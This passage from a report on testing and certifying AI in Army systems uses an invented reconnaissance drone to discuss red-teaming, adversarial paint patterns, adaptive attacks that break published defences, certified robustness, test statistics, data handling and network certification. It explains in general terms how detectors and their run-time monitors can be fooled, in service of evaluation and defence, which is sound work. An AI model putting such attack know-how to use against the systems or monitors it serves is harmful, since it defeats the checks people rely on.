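SABER exists because of the same gap between laboratory and field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) points out that in most demonstrations, researchers had complete control of the data and access to the inner workings of the AI. Tests with physical objects were also done in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* concludes that the security risks of these systems in operation "remain largely unknown". The risk could therefore be smaller or larger than the laboratory figures suggest.

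Two choices in the program's design would also suit the drone. First, the red team will get different amounts of information about the system, so that DARPA can compare an attacker who knows little with one who knows a lot. Second, the team must consider effects on multiple sensors, as DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) when asked whether defeating one would be enough. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras. A pattern that confuses a colour camera may not affect the engine heat that a thermal camera detects, so a second sensor could be a defence. The invented drone has only one camera, so it would lack that defence.

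DARPA also told applicants that it will combine several teams, so a team with only conventional hacking skills could compete. Combining teams seems right for the drone too. An enemy might steal the weights from a supplier's computer and then use them to design paint, and neither a hacker nor a neural network specialist would be likely to test that whole sequence alone.

### What sixty failed attempts show

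The drone's testers might paint a truck, fly over it 60 times and find that the drone detects it every time. It would be a mistake to report an attack success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

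The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.9%. One success in the 60 attempts would raise that limit to about 7.7%. They would need 299 attempts without a success to bring the limit below 1%, which would take up a lot of a nine-month program.

However, sixty flights over one truck on one sunny afternoon are not really independent. If glare from the low sun spoiled the pattern, it spoiled all 60 attempts. The testers would learn more from ten flights on each of six days, with different trucks, heights and directions.

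A bigger limitation is that the 4.9% holds only for attacks like those the testers tried. The calculation treats the attempts as random draws from the attacks the drone will face, but an enemy will not choose at random. If the testers used three patterns and the enemy designs a fourth, the limit does not apply to the fourth, which could succeed every time against all 300 drones. The test report should describe who designed the patterns, what they knew about the detector and how long they had, because these facts are better evidence of the test's strength than the number of flights.

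### Attackers who know the defence

Once testers find a pattern that works, the supplier will probably try to block it, perhaps by retraining the network with pictures of painted trucks or adding a filter that smooths out strange colours. If the testers then fly over the same truck, the detection rate may rise from 40% to 90%. This is weak evidence that the fix works, because they designed the pattern for the old detector. They have to design a new pattern with full knowledge of the fix, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

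Published defences have a poor record against such attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making it hard for standard attacks to find which changes to an image would help, without making the networks more robust. The researchers overcame six of the seven completely and the other partly.

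Developers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, but this helped less than one might hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen defences, most of which their developers had already tested against adaptive attacks. The developers may not have tried hard enough, or they may have been attached to their own work. Either possibility is a good reason to use independent testers. The problem persists and extends beyond images. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve recent defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero.

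These researchers chose which defences to attack, so their results do not show how often defences fail in general. They do show that a low attack success rate in the developer's own test is poor evidence that a defence works, and that even expert developers overestimate their defences.

The brigade expects some of its drones to crash in enemy territory with the weights file on board, though encryption may delay an enemy who recovers one. A white card suits this case because it gives the testers the weights and the filter's code as if an enemy had already extracted them. However, many enemies will not have the weights, the code and several months to study them, and a test that assumes they do may lead the Army to reject a useful drone. A second team should therefore run the attack without this knowledge. If the pattern works only for the informed team, better protection of the weights file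 would be worthwhile, but if it works for both teams, protecting the file will achieve little.

Manual 5000.101 tells test organisations to work with the program manager on contracts that give access to the models, including their trained weights. Without that access, testers would have to guess the weights from the system's outputs.

### What a robustness certificate covers

A mathematical guarantee would avoid this contest between attackers and defenders. One well-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The computer adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, has the network classify them all, and takes the most frequent answer. If the network gives nearly all the noisy copies the same label, a small change to the original image cannot alter the result, because the noisy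 versions of the old and new images overlap too much.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image, which again lie between 0 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has a probability of at least $p$, the answer cannot change within a radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With noise of 0.25 and a probability of 0.99, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or about 0.58. No attack within that distance can change the answer, however clever it is and whatever the attacker knows. This is much stronger than 60 failed attempts.

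The trouble is that 0.58 is tiny compared with paint. A coloured patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 numbers, three for each pixel. If each could change by the maximum of 1, the total change would be

$$\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 3} \approx 87$$

This is about 150 times the certified radius. Changing a single colour value in a single pixel from 0 to 1 already goes beyond it. At four centimetres to the pixel, the patch would be a square two metres wide, which fits on the roof of a truck. The certificate would be perfectly valid and have almost no bearing on the painted truck. (An attack outside the radius may still fail. The certificate just doesn't rule it out.)

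The probability of 0.99 is an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. Showing with 99.9% confidence that it is at least 0.99 would take about 690 copies, all with the same answer. A laboratory can manage that, but the drone's small computer probably can't do it for every frame. The guarantee also covers only the images for which someone has calculated it, and it ensures only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. The basic method is for networks that give a whole image one label, so it has to be extended for a detector, which also locates the vehicles.

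Some certificates deal with patches directly. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers different parts of the image with masks, so that at least one mask hides the entire patch, and checks whether the network's answers agree. On a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 categories, it classified 83.9% of normal images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it guaranteed the right answer against any square patch that filled 2% of the image, wherever the patch was.

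This is closer to the enemy's paint, and a supplier who offered such a certificate would deserve credit. But 2% of a 224 by 224 image is a square of about 32 by 32 pixels, which is smaller than the patch on the truck's roof. The method also requires the object to remain recognisable when a mask covers the patch, so it fails if the enemy paints the whole truck, because a mask covering all the paint would also cover the truck.

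## Assessing software quality when behaviour comes from training

The drone can also miss an unpainted truck on an ordinary day, because few of its training images showed trucks in that light or on that kind of ground. The software quality statement covers faults of this sort.

### The evidence for conventional software

Hilburn's 2021 briefing describes what quality engineers at the Armaments Center collect before they support a release. The drone's position calculation is a good example because it is ordinary code.

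The engineers start by reading the requirements, the design description and the test procedures. They check that the design defines which inputs the software accepts, such as altitudes from 50 to 400 metres, and how it handles abnormal situations. In Hilburn's example, the drone loses its GPS signal and should probably stop sending positions instead of repeating the last one. The design also has to account for risks such as an enemy corrupting the data.

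The engineers then analyse the risks against a realistic account of the mission and decide how thoroughly to test. The risk depends largely on how much control the software has. A position error of 100 metres is bad if a soldier reads the position off a map, and considerably worse if the command post passes it straight to the guns.

In dynamic testing, engineers run the code and compare its output with an answer recorded beforehand, here the surveyed position of a point on the ground. Each test traces back to a function and a risk. A review board tracks defects and looks for their causes, and testers repeat the tests after each fix. The engineers also track the build to make sure the version released is the one that was tested.

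Most of these slides include the same condition, "No Priority 1 or 2 defects based on a suitable testing strategy". Hilburn does not define the priorities, but they almost certainly come from the five-level scale that American military software projects have long used.

| Priority | Effect of the problem | Invented example from the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevents an essential capability, or endangers safety, security or another critical requirement | The code swaps two coordinates and reports positions in the wrong valley |
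| 2 | Harms an essential capability, with no known workaround | Positions drift by 80 metres during a flight |
| 3 | Harms an essential capability, with a known workaround | Positions drift, but resetting a sensor in flight corrects them |
| 4 | Inconveniences users or developers | The operator has to zoom in to read the coordinates |
| 5 | Any other effect | A spelling mistake in a log file |

Levels 2 and 3 also include problems that put a project's cost, schedule or technical goals at risk.

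Whether a defect blocks the release can therefore depend on whether it has a workaround, so a team with a deadline has a reason to find one. Hilburn lists schedule pressure among the difficulties of the job, along with missing documents and colleagues who tend to see quality engineers as "the bad guys".

### The Army's software assurance policy

The U.S. Army added to this with its software assurance memorandum of 31 January 2025, which defines software assurance as the level of confidence that software is free from unmitigated vulnerabilities, deliberate or accidental, and that it "functions in the intended manner". The second part of this definition is close to what the quality statement covers.

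A third party must carry out the first assessment of any software that is not yet in the system's authorization file, although the owner may reuse an existing assessment. An internal team then continues the work. The security controls normally include static code analysis (examining code without running it), dynamic code analysis (examining it as it runs) and the correction of flaws. The owner also reviews the software bill of materials and the supplier's ties to foreign governments. All of this goes into the security plan. An owner who cannot get an assessment done in time must justify this in the plan of action.

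These tools work well on the drone's radio software. Static analysis has almost nothing to examine in the weights file, because the file contains numbers and no instructions. Dynamic analysis can catch a crash or a memory error while the detector runs, but a detector can miss every truck in snow without causing either. A reviewer could fairly argue that such a detector does not function as intended, but the policy has no provisions on trained models or training data, so it provides no method for showing this.

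The policy also cites an Army directive on modern software development that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll later rescinded in a memo dated July 22, according to MeriTalk. This does not cancel the assurance policy, but a program should check for a newer version before relying on its details.

### Choosing an algorithm and certifying the data

Hilburn's version for AI starts a step earlier, when the developers select an algorithm. A quality engineer should be involved in the selection, partly to learn how the algorithm works and prepare the tests. The engineer asks whether the algorithm suits the military environment and the expected data, whether it can learn to recognise hacks, and whether it gives a confidence level for each decision.

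The question about confidence is too easy to pass, because the drone's detector produces a score for every image, but that score may be badly wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program trained to find a single missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said its confidence was nevertheless 90%, and blamed the training data. Military Times dates the test to 2021, so the program is old, and neither account gives the number of images.

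A better requirement would be that the detector's confidence is accurate. Testers can gather the reports in which it was about 90% confident and check that about 90% are right. They need to do this separately for each season and camera angle, because the Air Force program might have passed if it had been tested only on slanted images.

Hilburn also asks for certified training data in place of a design review, but the slides give no measures for it. According to Werner, the Army's small-business research later supplied six: completeness, uniqueness, balance between classes, accuracy of labels, consistent representation and accuracy of input values. Consistent representation means that the data set does not use two values for the same thing. If one team labels a vehicle "truck" and another labels it "lorry", the network will be trained to distinguish two classes that are the same. The accuracy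 of input values is clear for a recorded altitude, which someone can check against a map, but hard to apply to an image, because nobody knows the "true" brightness of a pixel.

Wrong labels in the test images also limit what a test can show. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to make mistakes on 2% of the images. Its chance of passing a 230-image test that allows no mistakes would be $0.98^{230}$, or about 1%. Someone should therefore look at the image again before the drone's testers count a miss against the detector. They should also recheck a sample of the apparent successes, because otherwise the corrections will all favour the supplier.

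### Withheld images and locked weights

For the training stage, Hilburn asks for expected results that the engineers define in advance, criteria for an incorrect response, and a withheld set of data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) goes further and divides the data into four sets.

| Data set | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the weights | Yes |
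| Validation | Checking how learning is going and adjusting the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Measuring performance in realistic operations, including unfamiliar or faulty inputs | No |

The fourth set is necessary because a developer's score on the third can be too high even if the developer hasn't cheated. Suppose the supplier trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 96.3%. The supplier would deliver that version and report that figure, although the version is no better than the others and would score about 95% on a new set of images. The real effect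 is probably smaller, because the versions will tend to get the same images wrong.

Under the manual, a trusted agent helps to develop and maintain the test sets, and the operational testers withhold their images from the developers. The manual applies to programs on every acquisition pathway. A small program can keep its test images separate cheaply. The brigade, for example, could photograph its own vehicles and give the pictures only to the testers.

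Hilburn also asks for proof that training is repeatable. Repeating the training exactly, with the same random seed, shows only that the records are complete. Training again with a different seed is more informative. If three training runs on the same images give miss rates in snow of 6%, 11% and 20%, the supplier was lucky with the first, and the training process is not yet under control. The Department likewise expects testers to consider that the same training inputs can produce different models.

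Locking the system against further learning before the test is a sound rule, but it should cover more than the weights. Raising the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces false alarms and increases misses without changing any weights. So the witness also needs to record the threshold, the image preparation code and the camera settings. Under the manual, testers also have to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another computer. For the drone, this includes the effects of pruning.

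### When a wrong answer counts as a defect

No detector can meet the rule against Priority 1 and 2 defects if each wrong answer counts as a defect. A missed tank could let a platoon drive into an ambush, so missing it is surely a Priority 1 defect. NASA's examples of the most serious grade of software fault include "failure to detect humans in path", so any detector that sometimes overlooks a person faces the same difficulty there.

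Counting failures also gives a misleading trend. In a conventional project, testers tend to find fewer new defects as the software matures, and engineers can fit a curve to the counts to estimate how many remain. *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025), a Department of Defense guide for program offices, covers this method. With a detector, however, the number of incorrect responses grows with the number of test images. A supplier who tests 10,000 images will record about ten times as many failures as one who tests 1,000, and will look worse despite testing more thoroughly.

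The Army could keep its rule by redefining a defect as an error rate above an agreed limit in a stated condition. The defect's priority would depend on the consequences of the error. For the drone, the limits might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Error | Possible consequence | Limit in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a tank | Soldiers drive into an ambush | 5% of encounters |
| Marks a civilian bus as a military truck | Artillery fires at the bus | 0.1% of encounters |
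| Marks a military truck as a tank | The commander misjudges the enemy's strength | 15% of encounters |
| Marks empty ground as a vehicle | A soldier wastes time checking | One per flight hour |

If the detector then missed 7% of tanks in snow, the review board would have one Priority 1 defect to deal with, and the supplier would know how low the miss rate must be to close it. People will disagree about the limits, particularly the one for buses, but it is better to have that argument before the test than to let a quality engineer decide alone, the week before release, whether 7% is good enough.

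A team could downgrade almost any detector fault to Priority 3 by arguing that a soldier can look at the pictures as a workaround. This helps with false alarms, but not with missed targets. In a 2020 exercise described in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an AI program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A soldier who checks the drone's detections in the same way can catch a bus marked as a truck. But a missed tank produces no report to check, so the soldier would have to watch all the video, which is the job the brigade bought the detector to do.

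The Department's software guide also includes run-time assurance, in which simpler software monitors a learned component and intervenes when its output looks unsafe. This has a similar limitation, because the simpler software can reject a report of a truck 40 metres long, but a truck the detector misses produces no report to check.

### What neuron coverage measures

Testers of conventional software also measure how much of the code their tests run. If the tests never reach the lines that handle a lost GPS signal, nobody knows whether those lines work. This measure is of very little use for a neural network, because the program does practically the same multiplications and additions for every image. A single picture of an empty field would run almost all of the detector's code.

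Researchers therefore looked for an equivalent inside the network. A network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which combines its inputs into one number and passes it on. DeepXplore, a testing method from 2017, introduced neuron coverage:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons that at least one test image activates}}{\text{all neurons in the network}}$$

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, where a neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen level. It is easy to compute, but a high score is also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and reports finding unusual behaviour that appeared only after coverage was complete. Full coverage can miss such behaviour partly because neurons act in combination. Just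 30 neurons, each on or off, have more than a billion possible combinations, yet two images can be enough to switch every neuron on at least once.

Later measures are finer. One divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another checks whether the tests produce outputs outside the range that occurred in training. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several of these with an adaptation of modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding criterion for conventional code. The original criterion requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the drone sends a report only when the score is high and the position is known, they need a test in which only a low score stops the report and another in which only an unknown position does. *Revisiting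 Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains a version for networks, which checks whether changing the sign of one neuron alone changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

A more basic objection applies even to the finer measures. Coverage is useful for conventional code because inputs that follow the same path tend to succeed or fail together, so a tester can try one from each group. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that this does not hold for neural networks, because inputs that fool the network are spread throughout the groups that the coverage criteria define. If so, a correct result on one image is weak evidence about the others in its group. Supporters had illustrated the value of coverage with the fooling inputs it helped them find. Finding such inputs is useful, but it does not show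 that a network with high coverage has few failures left.

The newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, a leading criterion from 2023, measures how the outputs of neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that adding tests can lower its score and that changing the order of the tests can alter it, neither of which one would expect of a coverage measure. Because the score depends on test order, a release reviewer could hardly use it to set a pass mark. Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for the criterion's strong results, because that evidence depended on an assumed ranking of which test sets were better.

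Another approach, surprise adequacy, compares how the network behaves on a test image with how it behaved on the training data. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it separately from neuron coverage because it ignores which parts of the network the tests reach. Surprise adequacy seems more useful for the drone, since it could show that every test image closely resembles the training images. But all these methods need access to the network's internal values, so the Army's testers cannot compute a detector's coverage if the supplier delivers it sealed. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that many new testing methods are inadequate for defence programs because developers and government testers belong to separate organisations.

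### Lists of failure modes and qualities

The DEVCOM Analysis Center, a US Army organisation that works on reliability, has produced two tools for assessing the whole system (Bond, 2025, *DEVCOM Analysis Center*). The first is an interactive "failure mode wheel" with 31 ways in which an AI system can fail. The second is a scorecard, adapted from ordinary reliability assessments, that covers areas such as model selection, data quality and configuration management.

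The center's engineers are concerned with many kinds of failure, including vehicles that cannot tell a tree from a few leaves, robotic dogs that struggle in tall grass, and soldiers who lose track of a situation because they work badly with the machine. They are also concerned with camouflage that deceives a detector, so at least one Army reliability office considers such deception part of its job.

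A list like this is most useful early, when the drone team is deciding what to test. Someone who goes through 31 failure modes will probably identify tall grass as a problem before a soldier does. But the wheel does not measure how often each failure happens, and Bond does not say how the scorecard weighs a strong result in one area against a weak one in another. Access may also be a problem, because the current wheel requires a military identity card and a government network, and others can obtain only older versions, with approval. A supplier without access would have to design the drone without the list that the Army's engineers later use to assess it.

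ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard from 2023, has a similar role. It extends the general software quality model, an organised list of characteristics such as reliability and security, to AI systems. It adds characteristics including robustness, transparency and the ability of a person to intervene, and it allows for systems that are not correct in every case. It can help the drone team notice that its requirements leave out, for example, how an operator stops a false report, but it does not set a limit on missed tanks.

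### How many trials a claim needs

Once the team has a limit, it can work out how large the test must be. The reasoning is the same as for the 60 flights over the painted truck, but with 90% confidence instead of 95%. If $R$ is the success rate to show and the encounters are independent, a detector that only just reaches it should have at most a 10% chance of $n$ successes in a row:

$$R^n \le 0.1 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln R}$$

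Allowing one failure requires a larger test.

| Success rate to show, with 90% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 77 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 3,889 |

Testing the 5% limit for missed tanks takes 45 encounters in each condition, which is manageable. Testing the 0.1% limit for buses takes 2,302 encounters without an error. At 20 a day, a single condition would take nearly four months of a nine-month program. The team will probably have to use recorded images for most of these encounters, or accept a looser limit and rely on the soldier who checks each report. Either may be reasonable, but a test of 50 buses cannot show that the error rate is below 0.1%, even if there are no errors.

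A test that allows no failures will often reject a good product. A detector that finds 97% of tanks is comfortably within the 5% limit on misses, yet its chance of finding 45 in a row is only about 25%. The chance of rejection rises with the number of conditions tested. If the team tests four kinds of ground at three altitudes, with 45 tanks in each of the 12 combinations, even a detector that finds 99% of tanks everywhere has a chance of only $0.99^{540}$, or 0.4%, of finding them all.

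The supplier might then ask for another attempt, and a team under pressure might agree. But if a detector that only just fails the requirement has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A larger test that allows some failures is better. With 500 tanks in a condition, the testers can accept up to 18 misses and still show at least 95% success with 90% confidence. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 99% of the time. This test is about eleven times as large, so the team might use it only for the conditions that matter most to the brigade.

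Department of Defense policy does not set these numbers, since Manual 5000.101 gives no sample sizes. The planned overhaul had apparently not replaced the manual by July 2026, when the test office still listed it on its page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*.

### Trials that resemble use

Even 2,302 successes support a claim only about the conditions in which they happened. The drone's detector, for example, missed 2% of vehicles in summer fields and 32% in snow, so what the brigade experiences depends on where it flies. If a share $s$ of its encounters take place in snow, the overall miss rate is

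$$0.02\,(1-s) + 0.32\,s$$

If one encounter in ten is in snow, as in the supplier's mix, this gives 5%. If half are in snow, it gives 17%, even though the detector is the same.

Something similar happened to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 and uses AI to find objects in military images. According to Bloomberg figures relayed by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose rate fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the training data emphasised deserts. These figures are from early 2024 or before, and neither account describes the images or gives their number, so they do not show how well Maven works today. Still, the drop in snow is large, and an average over mostly clear images would have concealed it.

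In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that Maven's AI was not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks on the way to Kyiv, and the system began to find things. The Army may not always be able to fix such gaps when they appear. Maven's users had a stream of satellite images and large technology companies on call, and a brigade with 300 small drones may have neither. Maven's users also knew that the column of tanks was there, which made the failures easy to notice.

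The drone team can look for gaps before the test by listing combinations of conditions. Four seasons, three altitudes, five types of vehicle and four kinds of ground make 240 combinations, which is too many to test thoroughly, but as few as 20 well-chosen combinations can include every possible pair, such as snow with a high altitude or a tank with forest. Manual 5000.101 mentions this kind of combinatorial testing and suggests measuring whether the test data contain the combinations that occur in real operations. Testing pairs can miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions occur together, and 20 single trials are far too few to measure a rate, but they can show the team which conditions to test with larger samples.

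The proportion of images with vehicles must also be realistic, or testers must correct for it. An unrealistic proportion is a particular problem for the safety score that the Army's small-business research produced. Suppose the score deducts 5 points for each miss and 1 for each false alarm. Detector C misses 2% of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 4% of empty images. Detector D misses 10% of vehicles but raises a false alarm on only 1% of empty images.

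| 10,000 images | Score of detector C | Score of detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Half contain a vehicle | −700 | −2,550 |
| 1% contain a vehicle | −406 | −149 |

C is much better on a balanced set of images, the kind a measure of class balance would encourage the supplier to collect. D is better over a quiet road, where one image in a hundred contains a vehicle. Both rows weight the errors the same way, so a team that compared the detectors on a balanced set could choose the wrong one even after thinking hard about the consequences of each error.

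None of these figures measures whether the brigade does its job better. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, notes that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. The drone might find 97% of tanks and still be of little help if its reports reach the command post after the tanks have moved. Some trials should therefore use the brigade's own operators, on terrain like that where it expects to fight, and measure how often the commander learns about a vehicle in time to act.

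## Checking the network interfaces

A commander can act on a detection only if it reaches the command post, so the drone has to join the Army's network. Before it does, an official must certify that the drone exchanges data correctly with the systems already there, and whoever runs the network must agree to the connection.

### Who certifies the exchange of data

The office that certifies the drone depends on who receives its reports. Under the Department of Defense's all-service instruction *Interoperability of Information Technology, Including National Security Systems* (2022), the Joint Staff decides whether a system exchanges data with forces outside its own service. The Army certifies the drone if it reports only to an Army command post, but if it also sends positions to Air Force aircraft, the Joint Interoperability Test Command has to certify that exchange.

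The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance for Interoperability of Information Technology*, a memorandum of 24 April 2024, sets out the Army's own procedure. The program manager designs the tests, submits the test process to the Army's Chief Information Officer for certification, and runs the tests. The manager, or the executive office above the manager, may then certify the system, and the certificate goes to the official who decides on materiel release.

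One person with a deadline can therefore design the test, run it and sign the result. The Chief Information Officer's review limits this, but it examines the test process before there are any results. A release reviewer should ask for the test records as well as the certificate, and check which version of the command post's software the drone exchanged messages with.

Programs can choose their own testers for joint certification too, but the test command must accept their data sources and evaluates the results itself. According to the Joint Interoperability Test Command's *Interoperability Process Guide* (2023), the tests should include a typical mix of messages, wartime loads and hostile conditions. The system's security controls must be in place, or the command may reject the results. The command charges for its work and ideally wants payment and a signed agreement 120 days before it starts,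 which is more than a third of the drone team's nine months.

The Army recently shortened its aviation tests, which used to take more than eight weeks and were offered only twice a year. In January 2026 testers took two weeks to examine two versions of the Apache helicopter, a Black Hawk, a Gray Eagle drone and a ground control station together. The U.S. Army's *Center meets interoperability milestone across Army aviation platforms* (2026) reports one minor and one major incident, which a board had yet to review, but does not describe them. Finding only two incidents could mean that the aircraft work well together, or that two weeks was too short to find more.

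### Message standards and waivers

The Department keeps a registry of mandatory standards for information technology. For drones, the U.S. Army also publishes Interoperability Profiles, which specify data links, networks, control messages and the formats of sensor data. The group that maintains these profiles includes more than 650 people from over 100 organisations. According to a U.S. Army (2024) memorandum on standards, a program needs a waiver to use a standard outside the mandatory set, and the request goes through the program's acquisition decision authority and the chief information officers of the Army and the Department.

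The drone's supplier can find many formatting errors before the formal test. The U.S. Army's *JSIL UAS Interoperability Test Tool Catalog* (2026) lists available software that checks a drone's control messages and sensor data against the profiles. Most of the tools are for the older of the two current sets of profiles. The Army does not distribute its data link tools, so the supplier would have to arrange for the Army's laboratory to check the radio link.

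A waiver of the certification itself is harder to get. The Army's program executive offices can approve one only for a system with no interoperability requirement, and the drone has such a requirement. For joint systems, only the Department's Chief Information Officer can grant a waiver, and only if the system meets a validated urgent need, the system is part of a pilot of new technology, or the service shows that compliance would cost more than it is worth.

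However, a system that answers a validated urgent need can usually connect without a joint certificate or a waiver, although the network's owner may ask for some evaluation. Other systems may get an interim certificate if they need to operate now and are making progress towards the full one. The drone could therefore connect to a joint network before its interface tests are finished. A reviewer who finds no joint certificate in the file should ask which of these exceptions the program used and which tests it skipped.

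### Permission to connect

An interoperability certificate allows a program to apply for a connection, but the network's owner can still refuse. The system also needs an authorization to operate, or a temporary authorization for testing.

The U.S. Army memorandum *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (29 January 2026) applies this to drones of up to 55 pounds. These drones need both an authorization to operate and an authority to connect before they join the Department's network. Models on the government's Blue UAS Select list already have the authorization to operate. If a unit attaches a component that needs a connection, such as a second camera, assessors treat it as part of the drone. The memorandum excludes drones that collect intelligence, so the program office would have to find out whether its reconnaissance drone counts as one.

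A drone needs neither document if it works in a *closed loop*, meaning that the drone, its controller and its viewing screens never connect to the Department's network. The brigade could fly this way, but soldiers would have to watch the video on a separate tablet and report the position of every detection to the command post by voice radio.

Older files may contain a Certificate of Networthiness, which the Army once required for every application on its network. The U.S. Army (2015) announced that the Risk Management Framework had made the certificate unnecessary. *army certificate of networthiness con* (2019), a blog post, cites an Army Cyber Command order to replace it with the Assess Only procedure by 2 July 2018. That is a weak source for a military order, but the change itself is clear from ERDC's *BUILDER SMS BUILDER Remote Entry Database (BRED) CoN Update 04.18.2024* (2024), a notice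 to users of one application. Assessors had examined that application as part of an authorization to operate, which replaced its certificate. A reviewer who receives only a Certificate of Networthiness in 2026 should ask for the current assessment or authorization.

### Five interfaces around a learned component

The drone's report to the command post is its most obvious interface, but a learned component adds or changes several others.

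| Interface | What can go wrong | Existing check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | A camera update swaps the red and blue values, and the detector misses more trucks | Repeated software tests, if they include recorded pictures with known answers |
| Output to other systems | A false report looks exactly like a true one | Field trials with vehicles in known places |
| Remote processing | A congested or jammed link delays the answer, or compression removes detail | Interoperability tests at wartime loads, for the delay; detection tests on compressed video, for the lost detail |
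| Delivery of new weights | Someone alters the file, or the drones end up with different versions | Security assessment, for an altered file; configuration audit, for mixed versions |
| Return of field data for training | The pictures reveal where the brigade is looking, or enemy decoys enter the training set | Security assessment, for a leak; records of the data's origin, for decoys |

Interoperability testers could easily overlook the camera. The Department's instruction covers data exchanges within a platform as well as between platforms, but the test command's guide requires interface documents only for external interfaces. The colour swap would not change the format of any outgoing message, and the pictures would still be the right size.

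The invented drone runs its detector on board, but a cheaper drone might send its video to a computer in a vehicle. If the detections take five seconds to come back, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved about 55 metres by then. The interoperability requirements include timeliness, so the existing test should catch this delay if the testers load the network as heavily as a battle would.

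Delivering new weights can also take longer than expected. Suppose the file is 50 megabytes and the brigade sends it to one drone at a time over a one-megabit-per-second link. Each transfer takes 400 seconds, so updating all 300 drones takes over 33 hours. During that time, two drones over the same road may run different detectors. The new file also needs its own detection tests, since a valid signature does not show that the detector works.

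Field pictures are useful for training because they show the places where soldiers use the drones. But if the supplier uses the detector's reports as labels, every truck the detector missed goes into the training set as empty ground, and retraining may reinforce the error. A person needs to label at least a sample of the pictures, including some in which the drone reported nothing.

The interoperability rules probably apply to the server that handles this retraining, though a supplier might argue otherwise. The instruction exempts technology used only for "simulation, training, test, or experimentation", but "training" there almost certainly means training people. In any case, the server also sends weights to drones in service, which goes beyond experimentation.

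### A valid message can be false

Certification normally shows that a message is well formed and that it arrives, but not that it is true. For example, the drone can pass without any test of its detector if a tester enters the position of an imaginary truck into the drone's software and the right symbol appears at the right place on the command post's map.

The Department's policy is broader. Its definition of interoperability includes whether an exchange helps the mission, and the test command's guide covers whether "the right information is received, when needed". But testers judge a system against the requirements its program wrote. If the drone's requirements cover only format, delivery and delay, nobody has to count false reports. The program could add a measure such as "at least 80% of the vehicle symbols on the map correspond to a vehicle", which testers could check by driving trucks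 through the area.

The numbers can be surprisingly bad for a detector that looks good in the laboratory. Suppose it examines 10 frames a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them. In an hour it produces

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 0.001 = 36$$

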